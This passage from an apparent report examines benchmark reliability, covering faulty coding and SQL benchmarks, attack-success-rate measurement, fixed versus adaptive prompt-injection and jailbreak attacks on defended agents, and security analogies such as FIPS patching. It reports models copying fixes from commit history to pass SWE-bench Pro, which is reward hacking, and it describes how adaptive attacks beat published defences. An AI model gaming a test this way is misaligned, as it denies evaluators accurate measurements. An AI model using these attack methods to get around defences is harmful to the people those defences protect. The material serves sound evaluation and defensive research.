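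The best models had nevertheless passed 80.3% of the tasks, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. If no solution could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would have been 72.6% by the pipeline's count and 65.9% by the engineers'. A score of 80.3% is about 587 passes, so the best model must have passed at least 56 of the tasks the pipeline flagged as broken and at least 105 of those on the engineers' list.

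It could do so because some broken tasks can still be passed. Some tests check too little and accept an incomplete fix. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, and the pipeline did so in 4.1%. Other tests require a detail that the instruction omits, which a model can supply by following the project's conventions, by luck, or by remembering the original fix. The Decoder describes a task whose instruction specified a single space while the hidden test expected two. A model that followed the instruction would fail, but one that knew the original code could pass.

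Some models copied the correct solution from the project's commit history, the record of past changes to its code, so they did not need to remember it. Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark for this reason. The score of 80.3% therefore contains some errors that raise it and others that lower it. OpenAI's audit does not show which effect is larger. Finding out would require repairing the tests and scoring the same models again.

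Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro in its index instead of repairing it, and its ranking of coding agents changed. GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on the other tests in the index. The replacement removed the loophole but also changed the tasks, so nobody can tell from the new ranking how much the copying had mattered.

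### Audits of many benchmarks at once

AI models can now audit tests on a scale that would be impractical for people. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major faults in 25.7% of them. The rate ranged from 13.2% for mathematics to 42.2% for safety and alignment. Safety tests often rely on complicated grading, such as another model's judgement, and about half of their faults concerned the grading.

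These rates are uncertain because the automated auditor makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on three benchmarks whose faults people had already listed. Between 41% and 58% of its findings closely matched a listed fault. The real precision is probably higher, since at least the maintainers' list for Terminal-Bench was incomplete. When people checked seven more Terminal-Bench tasks by hand, they confirmed 73% of the findings.

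Wang and colleagues also removed the flagged tasks from two benchmarks. Average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and the rankings shifted. Removal is weaker evidence than repair. If an auditor mistakes a fair but very hard task for a broken one, removing it also raises the average, but it makes the test easier rather than more accurate. A repaired task stays in the test, so a model still has to solve it.

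In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) audited their own audits of safety benchmarks. Such audits change a test slightly to see whether the result holds. They demonstrated five kinds of failure in the auditing software that could produce a conclusion without showing up in the reported numbers. Anyone who relies on an audit to justify changing a test, or leaving it alone, therefore needs to see how the auditors worked.

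### Other repaired tests

Terminal-Bench's ranking stayed mostly the same after the repairs, but BIRD's did not. BIRD tests whether a system can turn a question in plain English into a database query. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports errors in 52.8% of the examples in one official subset. One question asked about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the official answer used a column that also counted kindergarten.

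Database experts corrected 100 examples chosen at random from the 1,534 in BIRD's development set, and the researchers ran all 16 open-source agents from the leaderboard on the old and new versions of those examples. The relative changes in score ranged from a 7% fall to a 31% rise, and some agents moved nine places in the ranking. One agent, CHESS, went from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first.

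The correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.32, which corresponds to a typical move of more than five places among 16 agents. With so few agents, a correlation that low could arise even if the two rankings were unrelated. The sample had only 100 examples, but before correction it produced a ranking similar to the one from all 1,534 examples, with a correlation of 0.85. The corrections are therefore a better explanation for the change in ranking than an unlucky choice of examples.

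Two differences may explain the contrast between BIRD and Terminal-Bench, though Jin and Zhu do not compare them. BIRD had a larger share of faulty examples. Researchers also use its development set to analyse their agents' errors, so some agents may have come to imitate the annotators' mistakes. Correcting the answers would then lower those agents' scores and raise the others'.

Image recognition has a longer history of such corrections. Recently, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) relabelled ImageNet-Hard, a set of pictures that models often get wrong. The best of 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5% when answers matching either the old or the new labels were accepted. About one in twenty pairs of models changed order.

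Some repairs don't require re-running every model on the whole benchmark. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes how the group handled two faulty problems in January 2026. The grader for one problem was wrong, so Epoch re-graded its saved answers. The other problem was misstated, so the old answers couldn't be re-graded, and Epoch gave the corrected version to every model that had scored above 10%.

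Five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had solved the first problem, and only two of them also solved the second. Tier 4 scores came from 48 private problems, so each problem was worth about 2 points. Epoch skipped the weaker models, assuming they would have failed the corrected problem too. The results from Terminal-Bench make that a reasonable guess, but it could leave a few old scores slightly too low.

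A larger revision followed in June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the original 350. It gave the new edition its own version number and kept the old one available. The number of errors does not measure how far any model's score was wrong, because some errors may have been in problems that no model could solve in either version.

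Several teams have separately repaired WebArena, which tests agents on working copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites. *Surfer 2* (2025) corrected 71 tasks and changed the grader. Another team produced WebArena-Verified, which according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) has audited tasks and answers and a grader that always gives the same verdict on the same run. Even this edition did not guarantee identical tests. *Web$hell* (2026) had to leave out 23 of its 812 tasks because the researchers could not download the copy of Wikipedia that those tasks required.

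In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers checked every failed attempt and changed it to a success if the agent had clearly met the requirements. They kept the original score beside the corrected one, so readers can still compare the result with older work. But they corrected only failures, so an agent's score could rise but never fall. Each of these teams had reason to correct the test, but together their corrections have made it harder to compare published WebArena scores.

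### When a frozen test is good enough

The strongest evidence for freezing a benchmark is that the broad ranking of models stayed the same after Terminal-Bench and ImageNet-Hard were repaired. A team using either old version to separate strong models from weak ones would have reached much the same conclusions. On Terminal-Bench, it would also have measured the general rate of progress almost correctly.

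However, a high correlation is easier to get when the models differ widely. The 19 agents on Terminal-Bench included small open models and the best commercial ones, and no plausible repair would have ranked the small models higher. Leaderboard readers usually care most about the top few models, where small shifts matter, as they did for the first two places on SWE-bench Verified.

Decisions based on score thresholds are just as sensitive to benchmark repairs. By the fitted line, an agent that scores 48% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 would score 52% on version 2.1, crossing a 50% threshold for safeguards. OpenAI says that results like these inform its decisions about deployment and safety.

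Nobody could have known from the count of faulty tasks alone whether a benchmark would behave like Terminal-Bench or like BIRD. A team could get an early indication by correcting a random sample and running a few systems on both versions, as Jin and Zhu did with 100 examples. It could then publish both results. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every coding leaderboard should show its audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset, so that readers can see whether the ranking changes.

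## Safety scores measured with a fixed list of attacks

Repairing tasks and graders does not help when developers have prepared their models for a safety test's fixed list of attacks. Testers usually report the result as an attack success rate, which depends on several choices besides the list.

### How testers calculate an attack success rate

Testers begin with a set of harmful goals, such as getting a chatbot to explain how to set up a phishing website. An attack procedure turns each goal into one or more prompts, the testers send these to a model in a particular configuration, and a grader decides which responses count as successes. The resulting "attack success rate" is normally the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that worked, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026).

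The number of tries per goal therefore matters a great deal. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of K tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K

In a published comparison, a new jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The researchers had drawn 392 responses per goal for the new method and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, but had drawn only one response for the older method. With 392 tries, a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once.

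Sending the same prompt repeatedly can be enough to produce a high attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 prompts from another study and sent them unaltered to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses vary a lot. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as a success. The original study reported 31% with one response per prompt, and less than 60% for most of the elaborate jailbreaks tested on that model. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, a new jailbreak ought to have a higher success rate than plain repetition before anyone calls it effective.

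The choice of denominator can change the success rate just as much. For *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In one challenge, 0.4% of submissions got past the defence. But every challenge was beaten by at least one participant, so the success rate per challenge was 100%.

### The same defences under fixed and adaptive attacks

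A fixed list avoids most of these problems. It keeps the yearly rates comparable as long as the number of tries and the grader stay the same too.

A lower attack success rate may show only that a model now resists the attacks on the list. Nasr and colleagues observe that many defences incorporate specific known attacks, for instance as training examples, and that the lists consist of prompts that worked on earlier models. To find out whether a model has become harder to attack in general, testers need adaptive attacks, which they revise in response to the defence they are testing.

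Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Some of the defences protect against jailbreaks, and others protect agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page.

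For prompt injection, the team used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and travel tasks that comes with ready-made attacks. An automated search could query each defended agent up to 800 times per scenario. The median successful search took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence. The table gives success rates for two of the four models.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
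|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so it could not be used to test whether any defence helped. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it made MELON look far safer than Model Armor, although the adaptive search beat both about nine times in ten. The fixed attack understated the success rate by 89 percentage points for MELON and 62 for Model Armor, so the errors do not cancel when the two scores are compared.

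The 12 defences are not a random sample. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that plan an agent's actions before it reads any outside material, because their attack would nearly always have failed against those. For each defence they did test, they picked the attack they expected to work best.

Newer studies mostly agree, though the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks varies. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that generates new attacks for each defence on a small budget. On GPT-4o-mini, the filter PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let 28.0% of the adaptive ones succeed. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the strongest fixed and adaptive attacks, averaged across several defences. On one small model, fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time and adaptive attacks 41.8%, a gap of 20.1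 points. On another, the gap was 11.5 points.

Of the five defences that kept the fixed attack's success rate near zero in Ma's tests on GPT-4o-mini, only Progent also withstood the adaptive attack. Progent limits what an agent may do and doesn't need to recognise malicious text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for Progent on another model. The attack success rate was 25.8% without the defence, 4.2% with it under the standard attack, and 2.6% with it under an adaptive attack. That test used a single handwritten adaptive template, so a better attacker might succeed more often.

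*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail used ordinary program code to check each response before the user saw it. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

A low score on a fixed list is therefore sometimes accurate. But PIGuard and Progent can both score near zero on the same list even though only one of them stops a determined attacker.

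### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers who study image classifiers faced this problem years earlier. A change that a person hardly notices can make a classifier mislabel a picture. Researchers measure resistance to such changes by robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a model still labels correctly after any alteration within a set limit. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large model, so researchers estimate it by attacking the model and counting the pictures it still labels correctly. A weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is, and the researchers who proposed a defence usually chose and tuned the attack themselves.

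*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence and has no settings for the user to tune. Croce and Hein applied it to more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but one case, a version that used slightly more computation found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. For 13 models the drop was more than 10%. They proposed AutoAttack as a "minimal test" for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

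Unlike a list of jailbreaks, AutoAttack uses a fixed procedure to search for new alterations against each model. A developer therefore can't simply train a model to recognise the altered pictures from last year's test.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues built the public leaderboard *RobustBench* (2020) on AutoAttack. To keep the scores reliable, they excluded three kinds of classifier, including those that give random results, because these tend to make standard attacks fail without being much harder to fool. This made the comparison cleaner but meant it covered fewer defences. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues show why the rule was useful. They attacked a defence that has a random element and cut its robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Adaptive tests can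 be wrong too, and Zhang and colleagues had to correct a bug in their first evaluation.

Croce and colleagues also added an automatic warning. The first three of the four attacks use full knowledge of the model, while the last uses only its outputs. If the last one still lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2%, the first three have probably failed for some technical reason, and the score may be too high. A model with a published robust accuracy of 52.4% prompted this rule. AutoAttack lowered that figure to 18.50%, and repeating one of the four attacks from 30 random starting points lowered it to 7.40%.

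RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as still the most widely used benchmark of its kind, lists each model's AutoAttack score beside the lowest score anyone has obtained for that model, and ranks models by the lowest score. In April 2026, the model with the highest AutoAttack score in the CIFAR-10 table, 75.28%, ranked second because a different attack had reduced its score to 73.10%, below a rival's 73.71%. Another model's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20%, which put it sixteenth instead of fifth.

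The two scores differ by at most 0.2 points for 94 of the 99 entries. This is good evidence for the fixed suite, but weaker than it looks, because many entries may never have been tested with a stronger attack. The warning is also imperfect, since the entry that lost first place is not marked as unreliable.

### When two success rates measure different things

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions drawn from them. They require that the quantities behind the rates be worth comparing and that each rate measure its quantity accurately. Comparing the best of 392 tries with a single try fails the first requirement, as would comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

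The second fails when the goals are badly chosen. One of the 160 "harmful" prompts asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judge that, of ten prompts about political activities, answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering two would not. A model that answers the harmless prompts gets a worse safety score, and freezing the list would preserve that error.

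Graders cause a less visible problem. Suppose attacks truly succeed at a rate a, the grader recognises a share t of the real successes, and it wrongly counts a share f of the failures as successes. The expected measured rate is

t × a + f × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against two systems and the grader is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. These figures imply that the grader counts 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones as successes for one system, but 76% and 16% for the other. The systems are equally safe, and the whole difference comes from the kinds of mistake the grader makes. A similar problem has occurred in practice, where two graders often mistook a safe type of response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models.

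*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares graders with human judgement. An automated grader marked 6,642 responses to attacks as harmful, but people agreed on only 1,437 of them. The sample over-represents attacks that try thousands of variations until the grader marks a response as harmful, so the error rate may be lower in an ordinary test. On a balanced subset, four other graders averaged only slightly better than chance.

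The paper proposes multiplying each success rate by the grader's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that are right. A measured rate of 40% with 50% precision would become 20%. This removes false successes but can't restore real ones the grader missed. Testers would also have to measure precision separately for each model and attack. Keeping the same grading model isn't enough either. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that a grader's resistance to manipulation depends heavily on its instructions as well as on the underlying model.

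The tested model can also change while its name stays the same. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues gave models a secret key and ran 1,000 attempts to extract it, using the same 16 types of attack. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the key in 4.63% of attempts and a later version in 16.11%. Two copies of CodeLlama 7B from different distributors, both compressed to 4 bits per number, leaked it in 15.49% and 58.16% of attempts.

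These may be real differences in safety, but a reader who knows only the model's name could attribute them to a new defence or a new attack. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 security papers and found that 53 did not identify the exact model.

### Why adaptive tests make poor trend data

The best argument for keeping a fixed list is that an adaptive test measures the attacker as well as the defence. Adaptive attacks against PIGuard succeeded between 49% and 71% of the time on the four models that Nasr and colleagues used, but 28.0% of the time in Ma's test on GPT-4o-mini. Nasr's attacker could see the filter's confidence score, while Ma's learned only whether an attack had worked. The models, tasks and budgets also differed. If the lower figure had come from a test a year after the other, PIGuard would seem to have improved greatly even if its code had not changed.

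Human attackers are even harder to hold constant. On 29 scenarios that people and the automated search both tried, the search succeeded in 69%. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two scored lower than the search. In one contest challenge, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence, and 23.8% succeeded when the PromptGuard filter protected it. Different people probably attempted the two versions, or put in different amounts of effort, since the filter is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack.

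Testers can reduce the problem by keeping the attacker constant instead of the list of attacks. This means fixing the model that writes the attacks, its instructions, the number of queries, the feedback it receives and the grader. AutoAttack shows that this can work for years. But Nasr and colleagues report that automated attacks are less reliable on language models than on image classifiers, and that their own search varied a lot from run to run. A fixed attacker also goes out of date. Developers can train against it, and as models improve, it may fail because it is too weak, not because the models are safe.

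### Reporting a fixed and a refreshed score together

One compromise is to keep the old list for continuity and publish a second score from new attacks alongside it. In the invented example of a fixed list, the second score would have shown that most of the apparent improvement did not extend to new attacks. In real results with GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard and Progent look about equally safe under the fixed attack, but their scores differ under the adaptive attack.

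The second score can also mislead. The adaptive attack on Progent succeeded less often than the standard one, which suggests that this attacker was no stronger than the old list. Real attackers can use both old and new methods, so testers should count a goal as achieved if either set of attacks achieves it. RobustBench similarly ranks models by their worst result, but a model can keep a high place because nobody has attacked it seriously. Giving every model the same budget of new attacks would be fairer.

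After a benchmark updates its attacks, new scores can be compared with those from earlier years only if testers also run the new attacks on the older models. RobustBench can often do this because it keeps copies of more than 80 models, but outside testers cannot retest a commercial model that its developer has withdrawn.

The fixed list then provides the only unbroken series of scores, and it is most dependable for detecting when known attacks start working again. The jump from 4.63% to 16.11% between two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo is one such warning. A fall of the same size would be much harder to interpret, since the developer might only have trained the model to resist those attacks.

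## What computer security records show about frozen configurations and baselines

Programmers also keep fixed lists of old attacks to detect when a vulnerability they have closed reopens. The practice of holding something constant despite known weaknesses is older in computer security than in AI testing. It has been applied to lists of accepted faults, machines' software and datasets.

### Regression tests and lists of accepted warnings

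A closed security hole can reopen, for instance when a colleague restores old code. To catch this, a programmer writes a security regression test, a short program that repeats the original attack. The programmer checks that the attack succeeds against the old version and fails against the repaired one, then adds the test to those that run after every change.

A regression test for an old vulnerability can reasonably be left alone for years, because it checks only whether one old attack works again. Few engineers would take 500 passed regression tests as proof that their software can resist a new attack, but people are tempted to draw that conclusion from a fixed list of jailbreaks. A frozen regression test can still pass while the vulnerability is open, for example if a change to the surrounding software makes the attack program crash before it reaches the vulnerable code. Running the test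 against the old, vulnerable version would reveal the problem, so it is useful to keep an isolated copy of that version.

A baseline file lists known problems that the team has not fixed. Static analysers, which search source code for likely mistakes without running it, can produce a flood of warnings when first used on an old project. Some of these tools can save those warnings and then report only new ones. PVS-Studio's *Baselining analysis results (suppressing warnings for existing code)* (2026), part of the manual for one such tool, describes a manager who decides to check new code immediately and return to the old warnings later. The stated reason is workload, not comparability. But the team still measures change from a reference point that contains known faults, and someone who sees a report with no new warnings could think that the program has no warnings at all.

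Suppressions are instructions to ignore a particular warning or kind of warning. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, counted 7,357 of them in 46 Python projects, about one for every 900 lines of code. They traced 2,146 suppressions over time in ten of the projects, and more than 800 had a recorded lifetime of less than 309 days. That doesn't always mean a quick repair, since the study also includes suppressions still present at the last version examined. When developers removed a suppression, they usually did so within months, but other suppressions stayed for years. One project, yapf, still had some in August 2023 that dated from April 2015.

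The number of suppressions generally rose as a project aged. Some of the sharpest falls came from deleting code. In one project, the total dropped from 530 to 230 when developers removed 199 files at once.

About half of the suppressions in the newest versions of the ten projects, 952 of 1,873, no longer hid any warning, for instance because someone had fixed the problem and forgotten to remove the suppression. These leftovers can still do harm by hiding new warnings later. Among 1,537 suppressions, Hu and colleagues found 59 that came to hide more warnings than before, at least 184 in total, which the developers may never have seen. Six of the 59 had been hiding nothing until then.

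In *Quieting the Static*, Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023) searched 1,425 Java projects for suppressed warnings and judged two samples by hand to find out how many were real. One sample had 368 suppressions from filter files, which list warnings to ignore, and the other had 340 from notes in the code itself. Only 4% to 5% were false alarms in the strict sense, meaning the tool had identified a problem incorrectly. In 27% of the first sample and 34% of the second, the tool was right and the developers had left the problem in place. The remaining 61% to 68% needed no action, for example because the warning concerned test code or automatically generated files.

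False alarms are more prominent in Hu's study, where they are a common reason for suppressing a warning. The two studies probably differ less than they seem to. Hu and colleagues relied mainly on explanations from developers and students, while Liargkovas and colleagues had a separate category for warnings that rested on a wrong assumption about the program. Many developers would call those warnings false alarms, and they made up 34% to 40% of the samples Liargkovas and colleagues studied.

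These figures may not hold for a baseline that a tool creates automatically, because nobody has judged its entries one by one. Earlier studies that Liargkovas and colleagues cite found that 18% to 86% of warnings were false alarms, depending on the tool. Hu and colleagues also counted only 39 security-related suppressions among the 7,357 in Python, so how long suppressions last is weak evidence of how long known security holes stay open.

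A list of accepted safety failures could hide new ones if its entries were too broad, even though an AI team might maintain it more carefully than programmers maintain lists of accepted warnings about naming conventions. Suppose a team excuses all of a chatbot's failures on medical questions because the chatbot often gets one such question wrong. If the next version gives dangerous advice about a different illness, the team will get no alert. Recording a reason for each entry makes such mistakes easier to find. Microsoft (2025) announced better tracking and justification of suppressed warnings in its C++ analyser, to make suppressions clear and auditable.

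### Patches that slow a computer down

A baseline file leaves the program unchanged, but some security repairs alter the quantity that a benchmark measures. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) is a non-profit organisation that maintains standard benchmarks of computer performance and energy efficiency. Manufacturers run the benchmarks on their own machines, and SPEC checks whether they followed the rules before publishing the results on its website.

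In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in many processors that could let a program read memory it should not be able to access. Both flaws arise from techniques that processors use to save time by working ahead, so many of the fixes slowed computers down. The size of the slowdown depended on the processor and the program.

Suppose a new server is 6% faster than last year's model when both run the same software, and the patches slow it by 8%. The patched new server will score about 2.5% below the unpatched old one. The manufacturer could keep the comparison fair by leaving the patches off, but then the score would describe a machine that no careful customer should use. It could also retest the old server with the patches, if it still has one.

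SPEC explained its response in a Q&A document, *Security Mitigations and SPEC benchmarks*. For nine benchmarks, anyone who publishes a result on SPEC's website must state whether the tested system was protected against Meltdown and each of two Spectre variants. The answer for each flaw is Yes, No or NA (the flaw does not affect the system). Testers who install a patch and then disable it, even partly, must answer No.

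A No answer does not automatically prevent publication, but SPEC will ask for more information to verify that the system as tested is supported. SPEC's ordinary rules also require the configuration to be available, documented and suitable for running programs other than the benchmark, and to include all the relevant patches that the vendor requires. A manufacturer therefore can't turn off protections in a set-up that it recommends only for benchmarking.

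In a result SPEC published in November 2018, Cisco answered Yes for all three flaws on one of its servers and listed the exact versions of the operating system, compiler and firmware. SPEC does no testing of its own, so readers have to trust the company's answers, although a sceptic can check the version numbers.

SPEC decided not to add the statements to older results automatically or mark those results as non-compliant, saying there is "a value in a historical database". That is a reason to preserve old records, and SPEC never suggests leaving a machine unpatched for the sake of comparability. It hopes the new statements will help people make "informed comparisons". Readers can use them to see which machines had protection, but not to convert an unpatched score into a patched one, because SPEC does not publish estimates of how much the patches slow a system.

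SPEC had an easier problem than a team with a faulty AI grader, because its benchmark programs still measured speed correctly and only the machines had changed. The closest equivalent in AI is a change to the safeguards or software around a tested model, which a developer could likewise disclose beside the score. If the grader itself is wrong, a label can warn readers but doesn't correct the scores.

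### Scientific software with hundreds of known holes

Researchers who share scientific software also worry that security updates will alter their findings. They often distribute an analysis as a container image, which packages a program with specific versions of the other software it needs. Anyone with the image can repeat the analysis later under nearly the same conditions, but the image also preserves the security holes in those versions.

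Kaur, Dugré and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in Container Images for Scientific Data Analysis*, scanned 44 container images that neuroscientists use to analyse brain scans. They found an average of 460 known vulnerabilities per image (median 321), many of high severity and a few critical. Scientists often move an analysis between their own computers, laboratory servers and shared computing clusters, so an attacker who gets into one of these systems through a container might be able to reach the others.

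Kaur and colleagues write that scientists rarely update their images because newer software may be incompatible or may change the results, which is close to a concern about comparability. For example, a new version of a mathematical library might round numbers differently, and a tiny difference can grow over a long chain of calculations. Citing earlier work, they describe this as the general attitude in neuroimaging and other disciplines, and they consider it "not viable from an IT security perspective". They did not ask the people who maintained the 44 images, so some of those images may have been out of date through neglect.

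Updating removed about two thirds of the vulnerabilities. Before the updates, each additional package in an image added 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, compared with 0.6 afterwards. The update script failed on six images, three of which used versions of Linux that were no longer supported. The researchers did not try to update another six images, which were in a different format. On the remaining images, the updates broke none of the analyses the researchers tested.

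Kaur and colleagues did not check whether the updates changed the results of those analyses, which they said would require a full separate study. The case for freezing the images depends on whether the results would have changed. If not, the scientists have accepted hundreds of security holes for no benefit. Otherwise, two studies that used different versions of the software might disagree for reasons unrelated to the brain.

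As one compromise, Kaur and colleagues suggest finding out which packages affect the results and updating all the others. They also tried removing packages that an analysis did not use. This eliminated more than 70% of the vulnerabilities in one image and less than 1% in another, with no errors in the five images they tried. Removal helps comparability because it leaves the software that performs the analysis at its old version. But it takes a lot of work, and the smaller image is only certain to work for the examples the researchers ran when deciding what to remove.

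In the longer term, Kaur and colleagues want containers to install security updates every time they start and then run numerical tests before the analysis begins. This would fix vulnerabilities sooner, but two runs on different days might use different software, so the tests would have to detect any change that matters.

Vulnerability counts are rough, and a count of 460 doesn't mean 460 separate ways into a laboratory. When three scanners examined the same images, any two sets of findings overlapped by 59% to 80%. One scanner reported 4,453 vulnerabilities that the others missed, and 4,443 of those were in a single development package. An attacker can't directly exploit a vulnerability in a package that the analysis never runs, although the vulnerability may help an attacker who has already got in by another route.

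Kaur and colleagues also had to freeze their vulnerability databases to keep scans comparable, so they used the versions from September 25, 2019. Scanners look up each package in these databases, and a later scan may find more vulnerabilities because the databases have grown. Freezing them was sensible for comparing images within one study, but anyone who kept using the 2019 versions to follow the same images over several years would miss any vulnerabilities discovered after that date.

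These counts are now seven years old. In *Longitudinal risk-based security assessment of docker software container images*, Mills, White and Legg later studied how 380 images changed over three periods from July 2022, and noted that very little earlier work had checked whether vulnerabilities in container images disappear over time. Their sample was not specifically of scientific images. Benchmarks for AI agents also use fixed machine images, with the added risk that the agent being tested may look for the vulnerabilities itself.

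### Certified encryption and the patch that voids the certificate

Government buyers of encryption software have had a strong reason to keep vulnerable versions, because a product can lose its certificate when it is patched. US federal agencies must protect sensitive data with cryptographic modules (hardware or software that performs encryption and related tasks) validated under a standard called FIPS 140. NIST runs the validation programme with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. An accredited laboratory tests a particular version of a module in particular environments, and the certificate names both. Under the programme's rules, data encrypted by an unvalidated module counts as unprotected.

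When a vendor patches a validated module, the certificate still covers only the old, vulnerable version. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016), last updated on December 4, 2026, explains that the programme can vouch only for the configuration that a laboratory tested. NIST still strongly recommends patching, and advises organisations to address known risks quickly and have the new version validated afterwards. It leaves the decision to them because it lacks the information and authority to make it.

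NIST offers a faster route for modules whose vendors have repaired a hole in the public CVE list of known vulnerabilities. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) describes the steps:

1. The vendor repairs the hole and changes nothing else, apart from details that follow directly from the repair, such as the version number.
2. A laboratory examines each change and confirms that there are no others.
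3. The laboratory tests the requirements that the change affects and runs a predefined set of regression tests. If the repair alters an encryption algorithm in a way that requires new testing, that algorithm needs its own test as well.
4. NIST removes the old version from the certificate, unless the vendor can show that users can avoid the danger by following the module's security policy.

The vendor saves time because it does not have to satisfy most of the guidance that NIST has published since the original validation. In the last step, once the patched version has been through the process, the vulnerable version normally loses its validated status, which reverses the incentive to keep it.

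This route dates to May 2018 and took vendors and others two years of work to establish, according to *Reconciling vulnerability responses within FIPS 140 security certifications* (2018) by Thales, which sells such products. The testing laboratory atsec writes in its guide, *Zen or the art of FIPS certificate maintenance*, that NIST also waived its fee for these submissions under the previous version of the standard. But in April, NIST (2026) acknowledged that its validation process had struggled to keep pace with the number of modules and the speed of software releases, and described a project to automate parts of it.

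FedRAMP, the federal programme that assesses cloud services, had to deal with the conflict because agencies must both use validated modules and patch their software. FedRAMP's *Strengthening the use of cryptography to secure federal cloud systems* (2024) introduced a draft policy and explained that cloud providers may need to patch software before anyone can fully test and revalidate it.

Under the final policy, which FedRAMP (2025) adopted in January 2025, a provider can get software from an "update stream", which has the latest patches whether or not a laboratory has validated them, or from a "validated module stream", which has only validated versions. FedRAMP generally prefers the update stream because the risk from a known vulnerability can outweigh the assurance that validation provides.

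A provider may have good reason to keep the vulnerable version if it already has other effective protection against the vulnerability. Otherwise, it must update promptly or, if it can't, file a plan for dealing with the problem. Providers that use update streams must also keep evidence that major new versions went to the validation programme within six months of release. FedRAMP adds that tying a system to a validated module often forces other software on the same machine to stay out of date, so freezing one component can leave vulnerabilities in many others.

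At least one supplier changed its practice because of FedRAMP's policy. In August 2025, Bouncy Castle (2025), which makes encryption libraries, announced that it would offer patched releases of its certified modules. It told customers that they could use these releases without breaking the rules as long as the cryptographic functions stayed the same. FedRAMP is more permissive and generally prefers an updated module over a validated one with known defects, even when the update changes the tested functions.

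FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) contains the current rules, which accept both validated modules and their update streams. Using one or the other is optional, recommended or compulsory, depending on the class of certification. Providers could adopt the rules from July 2026, and they apply to existing certifications from January 2027, followed by a grace period. In October 2026, FedRAMP clarified that the rules do not cover an entirely new algorithm that arrives in an update, because no laboratory has validated it.

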